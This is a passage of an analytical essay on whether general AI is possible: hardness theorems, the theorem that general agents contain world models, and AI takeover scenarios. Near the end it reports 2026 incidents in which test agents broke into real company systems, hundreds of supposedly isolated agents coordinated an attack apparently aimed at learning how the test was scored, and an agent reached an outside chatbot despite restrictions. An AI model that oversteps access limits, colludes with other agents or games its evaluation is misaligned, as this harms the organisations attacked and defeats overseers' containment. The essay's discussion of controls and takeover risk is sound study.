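The strength of a hardness theorem is an unreliable guide to how well machines do on a problem. The result for chess is stronger than the one for protein folding, yet machines mastered chess first. Success depended more on whether the instances people cared about had structure a program could exploit, and whether an imperfect answer was good enough. As with the delivery round, a theorem about solving every instance did not rule out success on the instances that arise in practice.

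The physicist also argued that if one step of a plan can't be computed, the whole plan can't be either. *10 quick takes about AGI* rejects this, because there may be another way to complete the step. One of its examples is a long string of digits and letters presented as a hash, the output of a function that is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. No known computer could work out the input from this string, but it is the published hash of the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, so anyone who recognises it can look up the input.

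The post's further claim that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do goes too far. Modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard in *typical* cases, and people choose encryption partly by how much computing an attack would need.

Basing a cipher on an NP-hard problem doesn't guarantee that it is secure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built one on the NP-hard problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. To let the intended reader decode messages, they started from lists for which the problem is easy and then disguised them. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to get around the disguise. This didn't make the general problem any easier, because the cipher used only disguised versions of easy lists.

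Cipher designers now look for problems whose random instances are hard. Nobody has proved that the AES cipher is secure, but some newer ciphers have a partial proof of security that builds on a 1996 discovery by Miklós Ajtai. He showed that solving random instances of a certain problem about grids of points in many dimensions would be as hard as solving the *worst* instances of a related problem. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST chose a method based on problems of this general type, partly because quantum computers aren't expected to break it.

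Typical instances can also be hard when nobody designed them to be. This happens in the world of lamps and switches described earlier when the wiring is random. With few lamps per switch, a solver can usually find a setting that lights every lamp quickly. With very many, no such setting exists. The hardest boards lie near the boundary, at about 4.27 lamps per switch, where such a setting may or may not exist. Programs that must prove whether it exists struggle there with several hundred switches. Engineers use the same kind of program to check computer chips, in problems with millions of variables, because the structure of a chip makes these problems much easier than random ones.

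Approximation also has limits, which vary greatly between problems. For a delivery round with ordinary road distances, a fast method can guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know each other is much harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee, in every network, a group even a thousandth as large as the biggest, or any other fixed fraction of it. These are also worst-case results, and programs often find the largest group exactly in real social networks, where most people know only a tiny share of the others.

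An attacker trying to break a good cipher learns nothing from being nearly right, because a key with one wrong bit out of 128 turns the message into gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. Chemists looking for a new drug or a stronger alloy, however, can usually learn something about what to try next from a candidate that half works.

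## The theorem that general agents contain world models

A chemist can learn from a half-working candidate because she already knows roughly how her materials behave. An agent that handles many kinds of task seems to need similar knowledge about everything it deals with. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well enough at long enough goals must contain an accurate model of the environment in which it pursues them. That environment can be as small as a kitchen. If it had to be the entire world, the sceptics would be right that no general agent is possible.

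### States, goals and a failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, such as the possible positions of a robot and the objects around it. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent always sees the current state. It can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. A world model, in this setting, is an approximate table of those probabilities.

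A goal is a series of steps, and the number of steps is its *depth*. Each step specifies a set of acceptable situations and whether the agent has to reach one of them immediately, at the next move, or at any later time. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

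No real agent does all this perfectly, so the theorem allows a failure rate, δ. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 10% must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Researchers call this guarantee a *regret bound*, and here it must hold for every goal up to some depth *n*. Because the agent is compared with the best possible policy, it isn't penalized for failing at what no policy could do. If a fair coin decides the outcome, the agent must know that the chance is one half, but not how the coin will land.

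### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure that recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. We want to learn that number by giving the robot goals.

We ask the agent to raise one arm and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than *k* times. It has to raise an arm before it touches the door, so its choice of arm shows which result it considers more likely.

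When *k* is 3, the door will almost certainly open more than three times, so the robot raises its right arm. We then increase *k* one at a time. At *k* = 6 the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the robot still raises its right arm. At *k* = 7 the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect robot switches to its left arm. A switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 70%.

A robot with a failure rate of 50% may take the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In this example the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate would be from 60% to 80%.

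A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push counts as two steps and raising the arm counts as one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole table.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking around can manage without an internal model. Feedback often replaces prediction, as when someone balances a broom on one hand. But feedback can't help the maintenance robot decide between the repair and the engineer if the robot has to choose before trying either.

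### Longer goals need a sharper model

If an outcome has a true probability *p*, the recovered estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound is loosest when *p* is one half. For that case, the largest possible error in percentage points is:

| Goal depth *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 10% | δ = 50% | δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 24 | 32 | 71 |
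| 101 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Making the model ten times as accurate takes goals about 100 times as deep. The failure rate matters much less, since an agent that fails half the time has an error bound only 41% looser than a perfect agent's. The 71 in the top row is no constraint, because a guess of 50% can never be wrong by more than 50 points.

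The bound is also weak for rare events. For an event that happens once in 1,000 tries, the bound is about 0.45 percentage points even for a perfect agent at depth 101. That is more than four times the event's true probability, so a model that treated the event as impossible would satisfy it. Estimating the probability to within 50% of its true value takes a depth of about 8,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

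### Goals that end after one move

A second theorem shows that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a model of this kind. Suppose one lever opens a gate 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the agent gets a single pull. It only has to know that the first lever is better, and it would make the same choice if the chances were 90% and 5%.

The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability of the gate opening, from 0 to 1. Since those choices can't rule this case out, they put no limit on any single probability.

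A goal's depth is the number of steps it specifies, not the time it takes. "Eventually win this game of chess" has depth one, although it may take 60 moves. The second theorem doesn't cover this goal, because winning isn't immediate, and the first theorem's bound rules nothing out at depth one. So neither theorem determines how good a model an agent needs if it has been trained to reach one distant outcome.

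### Testing the procedure on 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so a possible outcome had an average probability of at least 20%. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering.

For agents with 500 steps of experience, the recovered probabilities were wrong by about 17 percentage points on average with goals of depth 10 and 16 points with goals of depth 100. For agents with 10,000 steps, the errors were 6.6 and 3.2 points, and goals of depth 600 reduced the error only to 3.1. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times, and a frequency estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about three points. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything these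 agents had learned about the probabilities.

The agents also violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals that a better agent could have achieved, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The recovery still worked because they did well on average, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst-case error.

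This is encouraging for the procedure but weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers had built each agent around an explicit model. An agent built without a model might not develop one. In a 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity encoded the position on the board. This is some evidence that a network can develop a model without being given one, but encoding the current position is less than modeling how the board changes.

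### Coin tossers, blind agents and deadlines

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but doing so has a drawback.

An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise chooses the better option half the time, so it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on these test goals without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 50%. Richens and colleagues say that even an agent with a very high failure rate must have a highly accurate model if its goals are long enough, but on these tests that holds only for agents that don't randomise. Cifuentes's error bound is also looser. With 50 pushes, an even chance that each opens the door, and a failure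 rate of 40%, it is about 18 percentage points, compared with nine in the original theorem.

Cifuentes's stranger result is that the theorem still holds when every state looks the same to the agent. On the test goals, a blind agent can do as well as possible by raising the correct arm and then moving at random, because it will eventually push the door often enough. It needs its knowledge only to choose which arm to raise. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve its goal without knowing that it has done so, and that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent can observe. A blind agent could hardly learn from experience how the door behaves, so the result mostly shows how much the theorem's definition of competence demands.

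He also shows that agents need to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires. Goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as "the door opens ten times in a row, or it stays shut three times in a row". Richens and colleagues used goals like these in their experiments. They are easy to describe, but it is hard to observe how well an agent pursues them. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance that it opens 200 times in a row is about 10^−31, so nobody could check that an agent was close to optimal by counting its successes.

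This raises a doubt about how the theorem applies to useful work. A joiner may be able to build a cabinet in 100 steps and still be bad at judging whether a door will open more than 33 times in 50. The theorem covers agents that are good at all goals of a given depth, including bets like that one. Its proof uses only a small set of these goals, and Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also work. It is an open question whether ordinary long tasks would work too, and it matters because those are the tasks people want done.

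The theorem also sets no time limit. The agent has to return to exactly the same state between pushes, which is easy with 20 states. In the invented world of 300 yes/no facts described earlier, which has about 10^90 states, returning could take far longer than the age of the universe and would still count as success. Cifuentes notes that penalising slow agents might make his result false.

The error bound is also almost uninformative in a large world. If each of the 300 facts is 90% predictable, even the most likely complete next state has a probability of only about 2 × 10^−14, so a table that gave every transition a probability of zero would satisfy the bound at depth 101. Someone could probably adapt the procedure to test one fact at a time, which would be more useful.

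Finally, an agent can contain a model without using it. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, and explicitly make no claim about whether the agent plans with it. They also say that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Engineers can still train an agent without giving it a model, but the theorem implies that if such an agent becomes general enough, it will have acquired one.

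*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and trains a language model to predict how software environments will respond. Such a predictor may well be useful, but the theorem doesn't imply that an agent needs a separate one, because the knowledge could be spread through the whole system. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), today's language-model agents have only partial world models, scattered across their prompts, weights, tools and control code, which makes the models hard to inspect and update.

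### The good regulator theorem

The idea that a controller must resemble what it controls is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room.

Their proof establishes less than the title suggests. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem, the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must be a *homomorphic image* of the system, roughly a simplified copy that treats some different states as the same. The original version also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

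Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the original good regulator theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Richens and colleagues object that the "model" is only the rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule could assign the same action to every state. A heater that is always on would count as a model of a house if it happened to keep the house at a steady temperature.

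Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues try to account for these with another theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can then describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives sensory input. Even if the agent regulates only itself, as an animal regulates its body temperature, the observer can still describe it as having beliefs about its environment.

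The beliefs can be as trivial as "anything might be happening outside", and they depend on how the observer chooses to describe the agent. So this theorem applies to nearly any regulator but guarantees very little about its model, while Richens and colleagues assume much more about the agent and derive definite probabilities. People who cite "the" theorem that agents need models may mean either one. Researchers also use "world model" for different things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists simulators, video generators and predictors of actions among them.

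### Agents smaller than their world

The theorem's agent is outside its environment. In 2019 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contrasted agents of this kind with *embedded* agents, which are part of the world they act in. Someone playing a video game could in principle hold a complete model of the game in her head, but not a complete model of the world that contains her head. The attempts to fit AIXI into its own environment, discussed earlier, deal with the same difficulty.

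Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton take a more practical approach in their *big world hypothesis* (2024). They suggest that in many learning problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor store the best action for each state. The agent must then make good use of limited resources. Because it can't remember everything, it may do better by continually learning what matters at the moment than by finding the best policy and stopping there, which is the usual aim. A hospital robot could forget the wing it cleaned last year and use the memory for the wing it is cleaning now.

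Researchers usually study this by putting an artificial limit on the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits can be arbitrary and get in the way of making agents larger. It describes a setting in which an agent of any size is limited just by being embedded in its environment.

If the big world hypothesis is right, no agent satisfies the theorem's conditions for the world as a whole. At best, the fixed probabilities and the guarantee over all goals could hold for part of the world for a limited time. This doesn't undermine the proof, but it means we can't use the theorem to work out what a general agent must know about the whole world.

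### How much of the world a general agent must model

Richens and colleagues conclude that, since their procedure turns a capable agent into a model, training the agent can't be easier than learning the model, apart from the work of questioning the agent. They argue that learning an accurate model of the real world is extremely hard, because the world is open and complex and data are limited. An agent can therefore be reliable over long horizons only in "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan with them. Elsewhere it will have to learn as it goes, no faster than the environment responds.

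Having the model might not be enough to control the world, either. In the world of lamps and switches, the agent knew the rules perfectly, but its planning problem was still NP-hard.

The theorem doesn't support the claim that an agent must model everything before it can be general, though. It requires a model only of the environment in which the agent's goals lie, to an accuracy that depends on how long those goals are. That model only has to give probabilities. An agent that plays pinball well over many shots may need to know how often a certain shot returns safely to the flipper, but it doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces.

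*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise. Its agent may be in any of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose a delivery robot works in two hospitals that look alike, except that at one junction the lift is on the left in one hospital and on the right in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the junction must differ between them. Suppose also that the robot always passes the junction, a wrong turn loses it ten points, and later rewards aren't discounted. If its average score in each hospital is within one point of the best possible, its memories in the two hospitals can overlap by at most 20%.

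But the robot doesn't need to tell the hospitals apart if they differ only in ways that never affect which action is best. Yamin and colleagues call such environments *control-equivalent*. Two hospitals that differ only in their heating would normally be control-equivalent for a delivery robot, although a complete model of them would have to include the boilers. The robot does still have to learn about the lifts, as the sceptic says.

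A model that covers only the relevant part can still support a very wide range of goals. Someone who knows a city's streets can plan a route between any two addresses, including pairs she has never considered together. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a few simple tasks might similarly give an agent enough knowledge, in principle, for any task in its environment.

Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, a representation of which things affect which others. In a town where nothing changes, a robot could do well by knowing that the café's sign is lit when the café is open. If someone might leave the sign on overnight, the robot has to know that lighting the sign doesn't open the café. An agent that can pursue any goal in a fixed environment doesn't need all of this causal knowledge,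 so adapting to new environments provably requires more of it than pursuing new goals.

A sceptic could reasonably say that people mean this second ability by "general", but it doesn't require a model of every environment in advance. Like a new nurse, a robot that knows one hospital well can arrive at another with an incomplete model and learn its way around in a day.

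## Takeover scenarios and how much prediction and control they need

A robot can start delivering medicines with an incomplete model of one hospital. Taking control from humanity or ending ageing would be far harder. The first would require a machine to overcome governments, armies and companies that were trying to stop it, and the second would require it to change what happens inside every human body. But neither task obviously requires a model of the whole world.

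### What each scenario requires

People who warn of takeover or promise abundance have at least four different outcomes in mind.

| Scenario | Prediction needed | Control needed | Resources needed | Limits that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system foresees and steers everything | Every event, including the system's own future | Any part of the world, into any state | More than the universe contains | Self-prediction and chaos each rule it out |
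| One system gains a decisive advantage over human institutions | What its main opponents will do, better than they can predict the system | Enough to stop opponents from shutting it down or recovering | Computers, money, and people or machines that act for it | Chaos and missing data favour short, robust plans, but no theorem rules it out |
| People gradually lose control to many bounded systems | Only what each system's own task requires | No system controls the whole, but people can no longer reverse what the systems do | Whatever firms and governments hand over | Limits on computation hardly matter; the speed of adoption does |
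| Near-unlimited benefits, such as an end to ageing | Which treatments or designs will work, by calculation or by trial | Fine control of living tissue for decades | Laboratories, patients, factories and time | Experiments run at the world's pace, and nobody can model much of biology well |

Of the takeover scenarios, only the one in which a system predicts and controls everything is provably impossible. That system would have to predict its own conclusions, which Wolpert showed no device can do, and forecast chaotic systems indefinitely.

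A "decisive strategic advantage" requires much less than the ability to model and control the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let one party dominate the world. That party would need to forecast how its opponents would react to each move, or be so strong that their reactions made little difference, but it wouldn't need to know next year's weather or the price of copper.

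The gradual scenario requires no attack. If people handed AI systems 5% of their remaining decisions about loans, hiring, news and police patrols each year, then after 14 years they would make fewer than half as many of these decisions as at the start, even if no system predicted anything beyond its own task. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and firms serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, so this shift could permanently end human influence.

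Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a milder view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They worry more about slow damage to institutions than about sudden takeover, but think such damage is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. One of their examples, social media, is less reassuring. Companies competed to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it was hard to trace particular harms to particular products.

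As for benefits, medicine often succeeds without a full model of the body. People took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Ending ageing is much harder, because so many things go wrong in an old body. Demographers have estimated that preventing every death from cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, since most of the people saved would be old and would die of something else.

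Much less ambitious systems could bring very large benefits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job is falling at least fourfold a year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few companies can now afford would be available to almost anyone, even if the best models stopped improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such gains to take decades to spread. They point out that electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

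### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI's advantages would not be enough for it to control society. They assume that an AI system will one day far outperform people in many fields. They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with the design of a bridge or a game of chess. A long-term goal is one where nobody can be confident that a strategy is good before trying it, such as raising a country's income over a generation.

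They point out that people facing a hostile AI would have AI engineers and advisers of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other run entirely by AI. The second firm wins easily only if AI is much better than people at long-term strategy.

Barak and Edelman argue that a forecast's error grows with its horizon until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Greater forecasting ability therefore helps a lot in predicting next week but very little in predicting the next decade. They say that a strategy with many branches of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess, would rarely succeed in a world with so much chance in it. They also doubt that a company's board would follow such a strategy if the AI couldn't explain it.

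Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, lawyers and judges 0.9, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or country, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But chief executives' scores rise from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, so ability seems to matter somewhat. We can also infer little from differences among people about a machine that could read every document in the company.

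Long-term strategists may also be hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only when it finishes a task, and has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It will finish about 37% of tasks with 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps, so it will have almost no successes to learn from on the longer tasks. Rewarding progress along the way helps if someone can tell good progress from bad.

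A commenter on the essay replied that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. Another objected that science and software design often depend on plans that take years to produce results. Chess is also an awkward example for Barak and Edelman, who note that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but that nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since engines became so strong that the human would add nothing.

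### Longer tasks and better forecasts

AI systems have improved a great deal since 2022, so researchers can check whether their lead shrinks as horizons lengthen. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes on half its attempts, measured in hours of skilled human work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

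The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May that a closely related measure was doubling about every four months. At that rate, 16 hours would become a working decade, or about 20,000 hours, in less than four years. But this extrapolation doesn't carry over to a ten-year strategy, which is long in a different way from METR's tasks. Those tasks contain a lot of work, and someone can check the result at the end. A ten-year strategy is hard because rivals react to it and the results arrive late. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This fits Barak and Edelman's distinction, although it is only two cases.

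Forecasting tournaments test foresight more directly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports the results of four quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems on Metaculus, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals led in all four, though one lead was small enough to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might not overtake them until mid-2027.

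Later results were better for AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

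Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI has reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that they do better in teams. Some AI systems may also be copying betting markets. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the recent tournament wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

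These tournaments mostly cover a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far lean towards the shortest horizons, so they can't show whether AI's advantage would hold for forecasts years ahead. Human forecasters provide some evidence that skill still matters at longer range. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A rival who could forecast five times as far ahead as its opponents would be hard to beat, even if no one could do better than guess about the next decade.

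Anyone planning a takeover would also need conditional forecasts, which tournaments rarely test. She would have to estimate how likely a government is to fall if she does a certain thing, compared with what would happen otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at such questions, and that experts believed AI still trailed the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI systems on a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the difference.

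Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because people already forecast them nearly as well as chance allows. AI matching people is consistent with this prediction, but a clear and lasting AI lead over the best human teams would refute it.

### Persuasion at machine speed

A takeover might also depend on winning people over. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence helps much with this, and noted that adults are not much good at persuading a child to give up a toy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared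 with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved ratings 12.9 points more and the debaters moved them 8.3 points more. In the first two studies, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

AI's advantage came mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced nearly 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

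In a separate trial, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. This gap is large, but giving away a few pence is very different from handing over a password or obeying an illegal order. The trial therefore hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act *against their own interests*.

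The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up of the donation trial found no lasting effect from either AI or human persuaders. A difference of one or two points could still decide a close election if AI had talked to enough voters, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that long conversations with willing, paid participants would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. AI's advantage in their study, which used a short task, is consistent with Barak and Edelman's argument, although Barak and Edelman expected AI to have little advantage in persuasion.

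### Being better than the opposition

Bostrom lists six abilities that could give a system great power: improving AI itself, long-term strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and earning money. None of them requires omniscience. A system that excelled only at improving AI might use that ability to acquire the others. Barak and Edelman answer that if progress comes mainly from adding computing power, a system can't improve itself very far by rewriting its code and would first have to acquire more hardware.

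Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue in their 2025 book that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity without perfect foresight. They compare a takeover to a game against the chess engine Stockfish. If the comparison holds, showing that one particular plan would fail does not show that the AI would lose. But Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas a new AI system would start with no army and would run on computers that belong to someone else.

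The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can overthrow a much larger society while knowing very little about it. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He didn't foresee the course of the war, and his men fled the city in 1520 with heavy losses. He won with better weapons, tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic that he neither planned nor understood. The weapons would probably not have been enough without the allies and the epidemic.

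### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object that warnings of AI takeover equate capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A brilliant system that can only write reports has little power. They argue that people can prevent disaster either by stopping a capable system from gaining power or by making sure that a powerful system does what people want. They think many researchers give up on the first approach too quickly and rely too heavily on the second.

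Organisations already limit what their staff and software can do. They can give each program only the access it needs, monitor its actions, require approval for important ones, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will want such controls, because unreliable AI is bad for business, and that regulators should ensure they are used. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

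In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that any country could turn AGI into lasting dominance. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, mostly in private companies, so secrets spread quickly. This is a strong argument against permanent superiority, but a short lead might be enough for someone prepared to use it at once. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute deliberately sets aside military AI. That is a serious omission, because a military system would have the most direct route from capability to power.

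Capability can also help a system get power that nobody intended to give it. A system that is good at finding flaws in software can gain access without permission, and a persuasive one can convince people to grant it. Limits on access therefore work only to the extent that the system can't get around them.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

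At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach was in April. In September, OpenAI said that an agent in a training run had contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models.

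Harm therefore doesn't require a model of the whole world, or even a long-term plan. An agent pursuing a test score has a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense, and they expected systems restricted to such goals not to aim to take over. They may be right about that, but the agents still went far beyond their task. If hundreds of them can cooperate without permission, it becomes harder to rely on one group of AI systems to guard another.

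The incidents are also evidence against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expect that systems will have to perform reliably in less important settings before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions. In these incidents the less important settings were tests, and the companies failed to contain the systems being tested. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out.

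On the other hand, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI took steps to contain its agents and later stopped some of its work, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to behave. Taking over a country is also much harder than breaking into a company. The agents would have had to hold on to their gains while governments and companies tried to remove them, and the incidents don't show whether they could.

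### From impossible AGI to safe AGI

Extreme risk from AGI comes mostly from systems that don't foresee everything. The impossibility of an AGI that foresees everything therefore doesn't show that AGI poses no extreme risk. Some people draw that conclusion, but they use "AGI" to mean two different things.

Heylighen (2026), a systems theorist in Brussels, makes a more sophisticated argument of this kind in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He considers an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to making as many paperclips as possible. It would have to allow for hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and every living person, work out how to deal with each, and check how all its measures affected one another. He argues that no computer could finish this task, so an AI with a single overriding goal is "astronomically unlikely" to gain the power to exterminate humanity.

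His own account of language models shows the flaw in this argument. He calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to compare. Language models still write good answers because training has taught them which few continuations are worth considering. An agent seeking power could likewise consider only a few of the possible obstacles, as generals and politicians do. It would make mistakes, but it would only need to make fewer than its opponents.

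Heylighen replies that systems that learn such shortcuts from human writing also learn human values. He thinks an AI trained this way wouldn't consider turning people into paperclips, because no ordinary text would make that a plausible step. This is his better argument, and it doesn't depend on complexity theory. But people also write histories of conquest, crime novels and war manuals, and developers train models to complete tasks as well as to imitate writing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had presumably learned from a lot of human writing too. Whether their successors behave well will depend on their training, so calculating the number of possible plans can't settle the question.

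### From possible AGI to likely takeover

Even if bounded AGI is possible, takeover could be likely or very unlikely. Suppose takeover by a particular system has four requirements: its aims conflict with ours, it gains access to important resources, it outperforms people who have AI systems of their own, and nobody shuts it down in time. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of takeover is about 66%, compared with about 6% at 50% each and less than 0.2% at 20% each.

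Multiplying in this way can also make the risk look too small. If ten systems each had an independent 6% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 46%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because companies copy one another's methods and learn from one another's accidents. Someone who believes takeover is likely therefore has to argue for each requirement separately, and a sceptic who thinks it very unlikely has to explain which requirement is so hard to meet.

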